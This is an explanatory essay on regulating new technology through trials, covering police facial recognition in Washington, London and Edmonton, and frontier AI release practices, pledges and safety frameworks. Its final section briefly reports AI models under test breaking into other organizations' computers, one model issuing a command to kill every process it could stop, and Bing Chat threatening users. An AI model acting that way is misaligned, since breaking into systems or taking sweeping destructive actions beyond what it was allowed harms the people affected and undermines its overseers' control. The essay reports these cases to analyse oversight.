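An agency can put facial recognition to other uses, such as comparing a picture from a security camera with a database of photographs, without any outside body's approval. According to *Facial Recognition* (2023), a presentation by Washington's state privacy office, the agency files its notice, drafts its report, hears from the public at meetings and publishes the final version at least 90 days before use. The local council receives the report but does not vote on it. The agency must "consider" residents' objections but can go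 ahead despite them.

Police must still follow several rules when they search photographs. They may not run a search from a sketch or treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest. They must tell defendants in good time before trial that they used the technology. Agencies must also test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with serious legal effects. The list Smith gave at Brookings included none of these duties.

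The law does not require agencies to stop using inaccurate systems. An agency whose system exceeds the 1 percent error limit only has to explain itself, and that limit is lax for a live camera. If errors are counted per face scanned, a system at the limit would produce about 100 false alerts for every 10,000 people who walked past. If independent testers find that a product is unfair to some groups, the vendor has 90 days to act, and the agency can keep using the product in the meantime. Opponents told legislators that testing a system during use instead of beforehand would allow "ongoing experimentation" on the communities most likely to suffer from mistakes.

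### The stricter version that passed one chamber

On March 6, 2020, the House approved a much tougher version of the bill by 63 votes to 33. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), a local council or similar body would have had to approve an agency's notice and then adopt its final report in a public meeting. Agencies already using facial recognition would have had to suspend it until they complied. People harmed by a violation could have sued. The House also added rules for companies that use the technology on consumers, with damages of at least $7,500 for each violation.

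The Senate rejected these changes. Negotiators from the two chambers produced a compromise, which the Senate did not adopt, and then a second, which passed on March 12 by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. The final version, as summarized in Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), still required agencies to report, but it no longer included councils' power to refuse, the rules for companies, or the right to sue.

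Entenman, who had wanted the three-year moratorium, called the result "a sensible compromise". House technology committee chair Zack Hudgins admitted that it was not perfect but looked forward to improvements from a new task force, according to Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. The governor vetoed the task force when he signed the law, so legislators who had accepted weaker rules partly because they expected further study lost the study too.

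### The promises of June 2020

Ten weeks later, protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer pressured companies that sold technology to the police. Three of the largest technology companies then announced limits on their sales. Axon, which makes police body cameras, had already decided in 2019 not to add face matching to them.

IBM went furthest, saying on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product, Rekognition, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. Amazon still allowed organizations looking for missing children and trafficking victims to use the software.

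Microsoft followed on June 11. Smith said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", as Bekker (2020) reported in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*. He also stressed that the company was not selling to them at the time, so the promise affected only future sales. As worded, it did not cover federal agencies or police in other countries.

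All three commitments were voluntary, and each company decided how long to keep its own. In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year halt until further notice. Microsoft wrote its promise into its cloud service terms, which barred customers from using its facial recognition for American police departments. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded, because it applied to "general purpose" software and left room for a system built for one customer. In 2023 the company won a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching for police and immigration officers.

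Congress did not pass the national law that Amazon and Microsoft had said they were waiting for. Members introduced a bill in June 2020 to halt federal use of the technology, and reintroduced it in later years without success. The two companies therefore kept their halts on sales to police, but departments could still buy from specialists such as NEC and Clearview AI. Smith had predicted in 2018 that problems would remain if only a few companies changed their practices.

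### A first law, or a stricter one displaced

Microsoft presented the Washington law as breaking a deadlock. Its statement welcoming the law called it the first that any state or nation had devoted exclusively to safeguards for facial recognition, and complained that many debates, including Washington's own in 2019, had broken down over whether to ban the technology. The events of 2019 give this account some support. A House committee had removed the moratorium almost a year before Nguyen introduced his bill, so the 2020 law did not replace a moratorium that was about to pass. Without the law, Washington would probably have entered 2021 with no specific rules on police use.

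Critics thought the companies had promoted weak laws to avoid strong ones. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that companies could "steer the conversation better" by getting ahead of calls for bans and moratoria (*Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*). He pointed out that bills in several states resembled one another and matched what the companies wanted. The Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had backed the 2019 moratorium, said human review was not enough to prevent misuse.

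The critics' argument fits the House version better than the moratorium. The House had passed that version by a clear majority, and it contained most of what the final law lacks: a body that could refuse approval, a suspension of existing use, and a way for injured people to enforce the rules. But the legislature's reports do not record what Microsoft thought of those additions. They show that the company supported the bill and that the Senate refused the House's changes, not that the Senate did so on the company's behalf.

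Microsoft may have hoped that the state law would end local bans, but the law left cities and counties free to adopt stricter rules, and some soon did. On June 1, 2021, a month before the state law took effect, the council of King County, which includes Seattle, voted unanimously to ban the county's own departments from using facial recognition (Li, 2021, *King County, Wash., Bans Government Facial Recognition*). The ban let people sue if the county broke it. Quartz's *Should the police have facial recognition tech* contrasted the ban with the state's "lenient" law. That November, 57 percent of voters in Bellingham approved a ban on facial recognition and predictive policing, according to the ACLU of Washington.

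There is some evidence that the disclosure rules have worked as intended. In August 2023 the state's technology agency was planning a new system for residents to log in to public services, which might include optional face or voice recognition. Its director published a notice before the agency had chosen a product (Kehoe 2023, *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*). He said the agency had already consulted the state's Office of Equity and its Department of Services for the Blind, and promised to follow the full reporting process if it went ahead with facial recognition. The law made the agency tell the public about its plans while they were still easy to change, as Collingridge would have wanted.

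But an optional login is an easy case, and the agency that filed the notice also runs the state's public register of such notices. Police have more reason to keep quiet about their use of facial recognition. According to GeekWire, the website OneZero reported in 2019 that officers from at least a dozen Washington police departments, including Seattle's, used a private mailing list to ask one another for help with facial recognition. If an officer asks a colleague in another department to run a search, it may not appear in either department's public reports. The 2020 law requires agencies to keep records that would allow an audit, but it doesn't require anyone to carry one out. In King County, a person who discovers such a search can at least sue the county.

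## Police facial recognition, 2020–2026: trials that went on while the law was written

London's Metropolitan Police announced in January 2020 that it would use live facial recognition regularly. That August, in the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had left officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Parliament passed no law in response. British forces rewrote their own policies, kept using the technology, and began new trials of fixed cameras and handheld devices. The police announced the start of the latest trial in November 2026, about two weeks after the government published its plans for a law. The body-camera maker Axon decided against face matching in 2019 but started testing it in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025.

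### Rules the police wrote for themselves

In 2022, Ryder's review called for a halt until new legislation was in force. Enser, the security installer, objected that the law might never catch up. The government neither ordered a halt nor passed a law, and it didn't ask the public what a law should contain until more than three years later. In his reply to that consultation, Gikay lists Ryder's proposal as a "blanket prohibition", although it was a moratorium.

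Meanwhile the technology spread, and by July 2026 around 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

One of the people it wrongly identified was Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. On February 23, 2024, he walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers told him he was wanted and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. They let him go after half an hour, once he had found photos of his passport on his phone. Tech Policy Press reported that the police wanted his brother for a crime against Thompson. Yeung and Li think people can decline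 to answer questions after an alert, but Thompson would have found that hard to rely on.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court. They challenged a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, nearly seven months after the stop, so the judges ruled on that policy and not on how officers had treated Thompson. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), human rights law required the policy to have the "quality of law". This means that people must be able to read it and foresee how the police will apply it, and that it must contain safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

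The policy allows police to use live facial recognition in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone they are seeking will be present. It also sets criteria for the watchlist. Senior officers must authorize each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting.

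The court dismissed the challenge on April 21, 2026. Thompson and Carlo had argued that the policy let the police put cameras across large parts of London. The judges replied that a power's lawfulness depends on whether clear rules constrain it, not on how broad it is. They also accepted that police could use "operational experience" to identify crime hotspots, because they took this to mean the force's collective evidence rather than one officer's hunch. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the cameras worked, because neither question was relevant to the legal issue.

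The claimants had kept their case narrow. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle or the policy disproportionate, or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, one of the grounds on which Bridges had won. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers that this left significant questions unanswered. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Tech Policy Press that the ruling was defensible in strict legal terms but left campaigners without a forum for their larger concerns. The courts regard those concerns as a matter for Parliament, which had not taken them up. In *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, Starkey (2026) reported that the claimants were going to appeal.

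The ruling also suggests that Bridges's lawsuit achieved something, because the judges found that the 2024 policy had filled the gaps the Court of Appeal identified in 2020, when officers could put almost anyone on a watchlist. But the force that used the cameras also wrote the policy and approved each deployment, so London still had no binding oversight. In mid-May 2026, a few weeks after the judgment, the police used the cameras at a far-right rally in central London. Carlo had warned that scanning political gatherings could discourage people from attending.

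### The fixed cameras in Croydon

Until 2025 the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from vans. That October they began a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of a pedestrianized shopping street. Staff could watch the feeds remotely, but the cameras ran only when officers were nearby to make stops, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

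The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests from 24 operations in Croydon, including those of a man wanted for rape and a woman unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* reports a single false alert among more than 470,000 people who walked past the cameras. Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of 42 matches in the six London trials they observed. Even if the police chose favorable figures to publish, the Croydon system was much less likely than the one in those trials to lead officers to the wrong person.

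These figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Scanning 470,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 faces would produce about 78 false alerts at the error rate that the National Physical Laboratory measured for NEC's software in 2023. The police in Croydon may have had better software or a shorter watchlist, or they may have raised the threshold for a match, which would make the cameras miss more wanted people.

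The headline rate of one arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for about 101 hours, or a little over four hours per operation. But the rate can mislead because it leaves out how many officers were waiting nearby. If there were ten, each arrest took nearly six hours of police time.

Besides arrests, the government later credited the pilot with a 10.5 percent fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, and a 21 percent fall in offenses linked to violence against women and girls. PredPol's advertising in Los Angeles relied on the same weak kind of comparison. If the cameras ran for 101 hours, they were off for about 98 percent of the six months. They could still have reduced crime by helping police put frequent offenders in custody, but to measure that effect the police would have needed to compare the area with similar ones without cameras, or to use the cameras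 on randomly chosen days.

The pilot ended in March 2026. In June the force announced plans to bring live facial recognition to crime hotspots across London's West End. The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, also extended their own trial (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

### What the government asked, and what it left out

By the time the Home Office opened its consultation on December 4, 2025, the question had shifted from whether the police should use facial recognition to how they should use it. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), published the same day, considered leaving the law as it was or creating a new framework with a single regulator, but did not consider a halt.

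The assessment also explained why ministers wanted a law. Police use of facial recognition relied on common law powers and a patchwork of statutes, codes and guidance, overseen by at least seven bodies. The Home Office thought these arrangements were hard for the public to understand and did not give forces "sufficient confidence to use it at significantly greater scale". The law was therefore meant partly to help the technology spread. Its safeguards could still be useful, but a law with this aim is unlikely to reduce police use.

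Government research gave ministers some reason to assume that the public would agree. About two in three people surveyed supported police use of facial recognition, although respondents also worried about misuse, hacking and mistaken identity. The consultation drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

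The campaign group Big Brother Watch welcomed the prospect of a law in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), and called legislation especially urgent because the government was already planning more deployments.

The consultation closed on February 12, 2026. Ministers had promised in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025) to respond within 12 weeks, by early May. The response took almost 38 weeks. In July Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords committee on justice and home affairs, asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she was taking so long. He also asked why, if she thought legislation was so important, she had let the police move from vans to fixed cameras without a proper legal basis. She replied that a legal basis already existed, but that wider and more consistent use across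 all 43 forces needed a robust framework. She said she was still settling the details because she wanted rules that could keep up with the technology.

Her second point, that early rules will soon be out of date, is a common argument for regulating later. Here it became a reason to delay the law while the technology she was waiting to understand kept changing.

### The proposals of November 2026

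The government published its response on November 4, 2026. It said in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it would create a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to oversee them. The new body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gives more detail.

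| | Metropolitan Police policy, 2024 | Government proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The police | Parliament, with a legal code that the government develops in consultation with the watchdog |
| Where police may scan faces | Hotspots, major events and protected sites, and places where intelligence points to a particular person | Areas where officers believe wanted people could be present |
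| Who approves a deployment | Senior police officers | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who can make the police stop | A court, if someone sues | A court, if the watchdog seeks an injunction |

The injunction is the most important change because it would let a public body go to court itself, which before 2020 had been left to Bridges. The announcement limits this to "extreme cases" in which a force fails to comply with the regulations. The proposals would bring Britain much closer to binding oversight, but the watchdog would have to persuade a judge and could not suspend a deployment on its own authority.

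The plans are less clear about who would approve deployments. The 2025 options assessment raised the possibility of the new regulator authorizing uses independently, as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office does for some covert surveillance. The November announcement describes a watchdog that would advise, scrutinize and enforce, but gives it no role in approving operations beforehand. If that remains the plan, senior officers will probably continue to approve deployments.

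The rule on permitted uses could turn out strict or very loose. Police use would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", but officers with a long watchlist on a busy street could nearly always believe that someone they wanted might walk by. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, suggested one limit in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, saying she would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine.

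In a harder case, reported in the government's own announcement, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. The software had presumably identified the other 79 correctly, but they were not necessarily "wanted" in the usual sense. Parliament will have to decide whether the police may use the cameras to check on people like them.

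The plans would also require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, which South Wales Police had lacked in the Bridges case. A separate legal code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition to fight crime.

Sellers did not oppose any of this in public. Sue Daley of techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, said its members supported "clear, consistent regulation", which she called crucial for long-term public support. They also have a commercial reason to want it, because a clear law should bring in more customers if legal uncertainty is holding police forces back, as the Home Office believes. The announcement came after an £11 million program to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales.

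William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on November 17. The new body is likely to absorb his office. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) listed what the plans left open. He asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which in a code of practice, how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular technology worked and was acceptable. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He had seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways, and he called the need for legislation urgent.

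The plans are to become part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote. Britain took about ten years from London's first trial in 2016 to reach firm proposals for a law, and more than six of those years came after the Bridges judgment. Once the law takes effect, the Home Office wants it to run for at least three years before deciding whether to review it.

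### Handheld scanners

Sixteen days after the government's response, Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police had announced a trial in which 100 officers would use handheld facial recognition. Privacy International (2026), another campaign group, said the trial was due to last six months.

The officers use a phone app to photograph someone's face and compare it with police databases on the spot. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, argued that this would let officers confirm someone's identity without arresting them and taking them to a police station, Computer Weekly reported. That could spare some people hours in custody, but it might not have helped Thompson, because the software had already mistaken him for his brother.

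The public first heard of the plan in February 2026, when Khan confirmed it when questioned by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, which is elected to hold the mayor to account. According to a London Assembly press release, he said the pilot would involve about 100 devices and cost about £763,000. At the time, the force still stated on its website that it did not use the technology. It had also been slow to publish information online about its first live facial recognition trials.

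South Wales Police had already used similar devices. Big Brother Watch found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the scans there but only 7 percent of the population. On those figures, officers scanned them about four times as often per head as everyone else. The comparison does not account for who was on the streets where officers worked, but it is a good reason to record whom officers scan in London and why.

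Big Brother Watch wants the police to halt new deployments until Parliament passes a law. When the London plan became public, the group warned in *Met police to trial Orwellian face scanning app* (2026) that the force's pilots "quietly become permanent fixtures". The new trial should end around May 2027. Unless Parliament moves unusually fast, the new law will come too late to set the trial's conditions.

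### Axon returns to face matching

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the leading supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2019 its outside AI ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on those cameras, saying the technology was not reliable enough to be ethically justified. Axon agreed. The commitment was voluntary, like the limits Amazon and Microsoft set on their sales a year later, so Axon could decide when to end it.

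The board broke up in 2022, when its chair, Barry Friedman, and seven other members resigned in protest over Axon's plans for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon announced the Edmonton trial in 2025 without their involvement.

Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was starting again because it had continued its research in the laboratory, the technology had become "significantly more accurate", oversight frameworks were clearer, and the police wanted it. In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, he described the trial as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said it would show how the system performed and what safeguards it needed, and that Axon could apply the lessons to later evaluations, including in the United States.

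This is much closer to the trial-then-regulate position than anything on record from PredPol or NEC. Smith admitted there were risks and presented real use as the way to learn to control them. But he spoke of "oversight frameworks" and did not promise to support a binding law afterward.

Axon also had a commercial interest in going first. It had recently beaten its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, to a contract for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's body cameras. Motorola said it could add facial recognition to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to pick people out proactively. It did not rule out doing so in the future. If the Edmonton trial went well, Axon would have a field-tested product before its rival. This is an inference about Axon's incentives and does not show that Smith's stated reasons were insincere.

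Friedman, now a law professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but he saw none of the transparency and accountability that should come with one. He wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy, and local legislators to debate the technology before police used it. He thought the decision should not belong to the police alone, and "certainly not" to vendors.

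His request for the evaluations was reasonable. Axon had accepted in 2019 that the technology was not good enough, so its own tests since then were the main evidence for reversing its position. The company also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy, especially for people with darker skin.

### The trial in Edmonton

Edmonton police and Axon announced the trial on December 2, 2025, and about 50 officers began wearing the cameras that week. The trial was to run until the end of the month, in daylight only. The system searched for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape, and for 724 people on a separate list with warrants for serious crimes. Together the two lists had 7,065 names, equivalent to roughly seven per thousand city residents. Axon's director of responsible AI, Ann-Li Cooke, said the system targeted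 people with serious offenses.

As a safeguard, officers did not learn during a shift whether the software had found a match. Trained staff reviewed the results later at the station, so a false match could not lead to a wrongful stop in the street. The police also said that matching should happen only when officers were investigating something or answering a call, not while they walked through a crowd. People near the cameras had not agreed to take part, but they ran far less risk than passers-by in London had.

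The same safeguard limited what the police could learn. They could find out how well the cameras worked in winter light and cold, and how often reviewers rejected a match, but not whether an officer who received an alert would treat someone more roughly or draw a weapon sooner. Those risks matter a great deal for a system meant to warn officers about dangerous people. If the police adopt live alerts, they will first test those risks in practice when officers start receiving the alerts.

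Axon did not make the face-matching software and at first declined to name its supplier. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* later identified the supplier as Corsight AI, whose software Essex Police use for live facial recognition in England. Essex had paused its deployments after an early assessment warned that the system might be biased. Corsight also holds a British Standards Institution certificate, which it received after an independent assessment.

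A "critical fault" then prevented the system from making any matches for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial, and the police asked to continue for three more weeks in January. It is unclear whether they received permission.

By then the police were also in a dispute with Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. They had sent her office the required privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. They argued that provincial regulations required them to submit it but not to wait for her response before a proof of concept. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports McLeod's reply that they needed her approval and that there is "no exception in the act for pilots". She warned that the trial might end before she finished her review.

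Under the police's interpretation, a regulator can study a short trial but cannot prevent it. The Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar distinction between trials and permanent use in Bridges, where it held that the equality duty is the same for both.

The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had already reviewed the plan in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the commission had no objections because the project was only a proof of concept to collect data. Calling it a trial therefore lowered scrutiny, although the system would scan the faces of people who had not volunteered.

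Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the trial had no legal basis. Henderson disputes this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (April 2026), Robertson calls the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she has observed in Canada. Henderson said the police would issue a report before taking any further action, but as of April 2026 they had not done so.

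### Did long use inform lawmakers or commit them?

Supporters of Britain's approach can argue that an early law would have rested on poor evidence. If Parliament had legislated in 2019, it would have had reports that most of the system's alerts were wrong, and it might have banned a tool that later helped police find people wanted for rape and kidnapping. Neil Basu, a former head of counterterrorism policing, made a similar point in support of the November proposals, saying that live facial recognition "had a difficult start" like all new technologies. The Croydon results show that the system, and perhaps the way police use it, improved a great deal.

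Parliament could have regulated police facial recognition without banning it or leaving it to police policy for ten years. Most of the safeguards proposed in 2026 address problems that Fussey and Murray or the Court of Appeal had identified by 2020: the lack of a regulator with clear authority, of independent checks for bias, and of limits on locations and watchlists. Lawmakers could have dealt with all of these without knowing how many arrests the cameras would lead to in Croydon. The later years of use mainly added evidence of benefits, much of it gathered by the police themselves.

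Campaigners go further and argue that each pilot makes the technology harder to refuse. Politics is a bigger obstacle to a halt than equipment, since police can withdraw the vans and about 25 of the 43 forces had not started using the technology. A home secretary who ordered a halt would have to answer for wanted people whom police might otherwise have caught, but nobody could name in advance the people it would spare a mistaken stop.

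That pressure could explain why the Home Office never considered a halt, but so could the simpler fact that ministers wanted the police to use the technology and most of the people surveyed agreed with them. There is no record of anyone in government wanting to refuse it and finding that it was too late. Unfavorable results did not end its use. Fussey and Murray called in July 2019 for the trials to stop, but six months later the Metropolitan Police adopted the technology permanently. Essex Police stopped by their own decision when an assessment warned of bias, but they were scanning faces again in Brentwood in May 2026.

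Scotland has chosen the opposite order. Its government confirmed in June 2026 that it intends to ensure police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Scottish lawmakers can study the results from London and Cardiff and still reject the technology without taking away a tool their police already use. They have this choice partly because people in England and Wales went through the trials first. Axon similarly hopes to use what it learns in Edmonton when it evaluates the technology in the United States.

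Edmonton could still refuse too. Its trial was short and needed few new devices, because Alberta has required all its police to wear body cameras since 2023. But that requirement would also make expansion easy, because Edmonton's police could extend face matching to many more officers through cameras they already wear, whereas London had to buy vans and put up visible cameras.

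## Frontier AI pledges, 2019–2026: release as a test, and promises to pause

Axon needed a police force willing to test its cameras, but companies that develop frontier AI can build a model, test it on their own computers and release it to the public without a partner. From 2019 onward OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its releases as a way to learn about AI's effects, and by 2024 most leading developers had also promised to stop if a model became too dangerous. These commitments were voluntary, although lawmakers have since based statutes on some of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after models under test had broken into other organizations' computers.

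### Releasing in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld it because people might use it to produce spam or fake news, and published a version about a twelfth the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

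OpenAI could not have taken back any of these releases, since anyone who had downloaded a model could keep it. It did not fully control the schedule either, because two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model that August. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers use it through an API. This gave the company something to sell. It also let the company watch for misuse and cut people off, which brought its releases closer to the small, reversible trials that Collingridge's work supports.

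OpenAI releases AI systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from real use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It explained why in two statements in early 2023. Laboratory tests cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so some problems appear only after release. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, a surprise should do limited damage, and the company can fix the cause before the next step. Gradual release also gives the public and lawmakers time to adapt to a technology they can try for themselves.

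Testing AI by releasing it works best for harms that are common and easy to see. A chatbot that threatens its users will do so in front of many people, as Bing Chat did in 2023, but a model that could help one user in ten million make a biological weapon might look harmless for years. This approach also depends on developers pausing between steps long enough to learn something, which is harder when a successful release attracts competitors. Google hurried to launch a rival after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

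OpenAI still defends using release as a test. IT Brief reports that OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff access to a model under new controls. In one case the model tried to clear stuck processes with a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI said that deployment reveals behavior that earlier tests miss, and that it had found and fixed gaps this way before giving more people access. Exposing a developer's own staff to a model's mistakes is easier to justify than exposing the public to them.

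### The six-month pause that companies declined

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signers, including computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent experts could check.

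The signers did not ask anyone to withdraw a product, so millions of people could have kept using GPT-4 and researchers could have kept studying it. The usual objection that a halt prevents learning from real use was therefore weak. A pause would, however, have delayed knowledge about more powerful models.

No leading developer agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which suggests that a six-month halt to its largest training runs would have had little effect on it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doubted that a pause could work unless governments were involved. That is a serious objection to voluntary restraint, because a company that stops alone may fall behind, but it supports passing a law rather than continuing without one.

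Self-interest could also favor a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter two weeks after incorporating his AI company, xAI, which had no model on the market and would have gained from a six-month pause by its rivals. His interest is not evidence of the motives of the thousands of others who signed.

### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

Four months after the letter, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments. Among other things, companies promised to have experts attack their models to look for dangerous abilities before release (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could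 and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the files containing a model's parameters, because anyone who steals these files has the model.

The companies said they intended to keep the voluntary White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This made the commitments a national version of "regulate later". The companies promised to test for dangerous abilities, but they did not promise to hold back a model that had them.

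Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organized by the British and South Korean governments. They included the main American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. If a company could not bring a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, took part in assessing the risks.

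The newest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, is weaker on this point. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | 10 |
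| Main promise | Test models before release, protect them from theft and report on them | Publish a framework with limits on severe risk | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None |
| What triggers a halt | Nothing | Risk above a limit that the company sets and cannot get back under | No common limit |

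### A stop rule that the developer applies to itself

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. A framework makes developing a model something like a trial with a stop rule. In a progress report before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described its framework as based partly on iterative deployment.

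The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives real help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI will not release a model above the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during development for any model above the Critical threshold.

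OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Development therefore stops only if the tests detect the dangerous ability, the advisers recommend stopping, the executives agree, and nobody raises the threshold first. If each of these four conditions holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a dangerous model will bring development to a stop only 66 percent of the time. Everyone who makes these judgments works for the company or sits on its board, and the company loses money if they decide to stop.

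METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and proposed such policies in 2023, compared twelve developers' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. All twelve developers reserved the right to update their policies.

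The thresholds are also open to interpretation. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A developer could argue that a model which had broken into several such systems had not yet shown it could exploit the most severe kind of flaw. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), the policy says OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would be good enough. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI lift the halt once it had written the standards, even if it had not yet met them, although the policy elsewhere requires the safeguards themselves.

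### Checking whether companies kept their word

A year after the White House pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies were technically meeting most of them, often in a weak form. For instance, they had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws in their systems. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the pledge was worded so vaguely that such a program arguably complied. Others valued the pledges as prototypes that came faster than a law and let policymakers see how possible rules might work.

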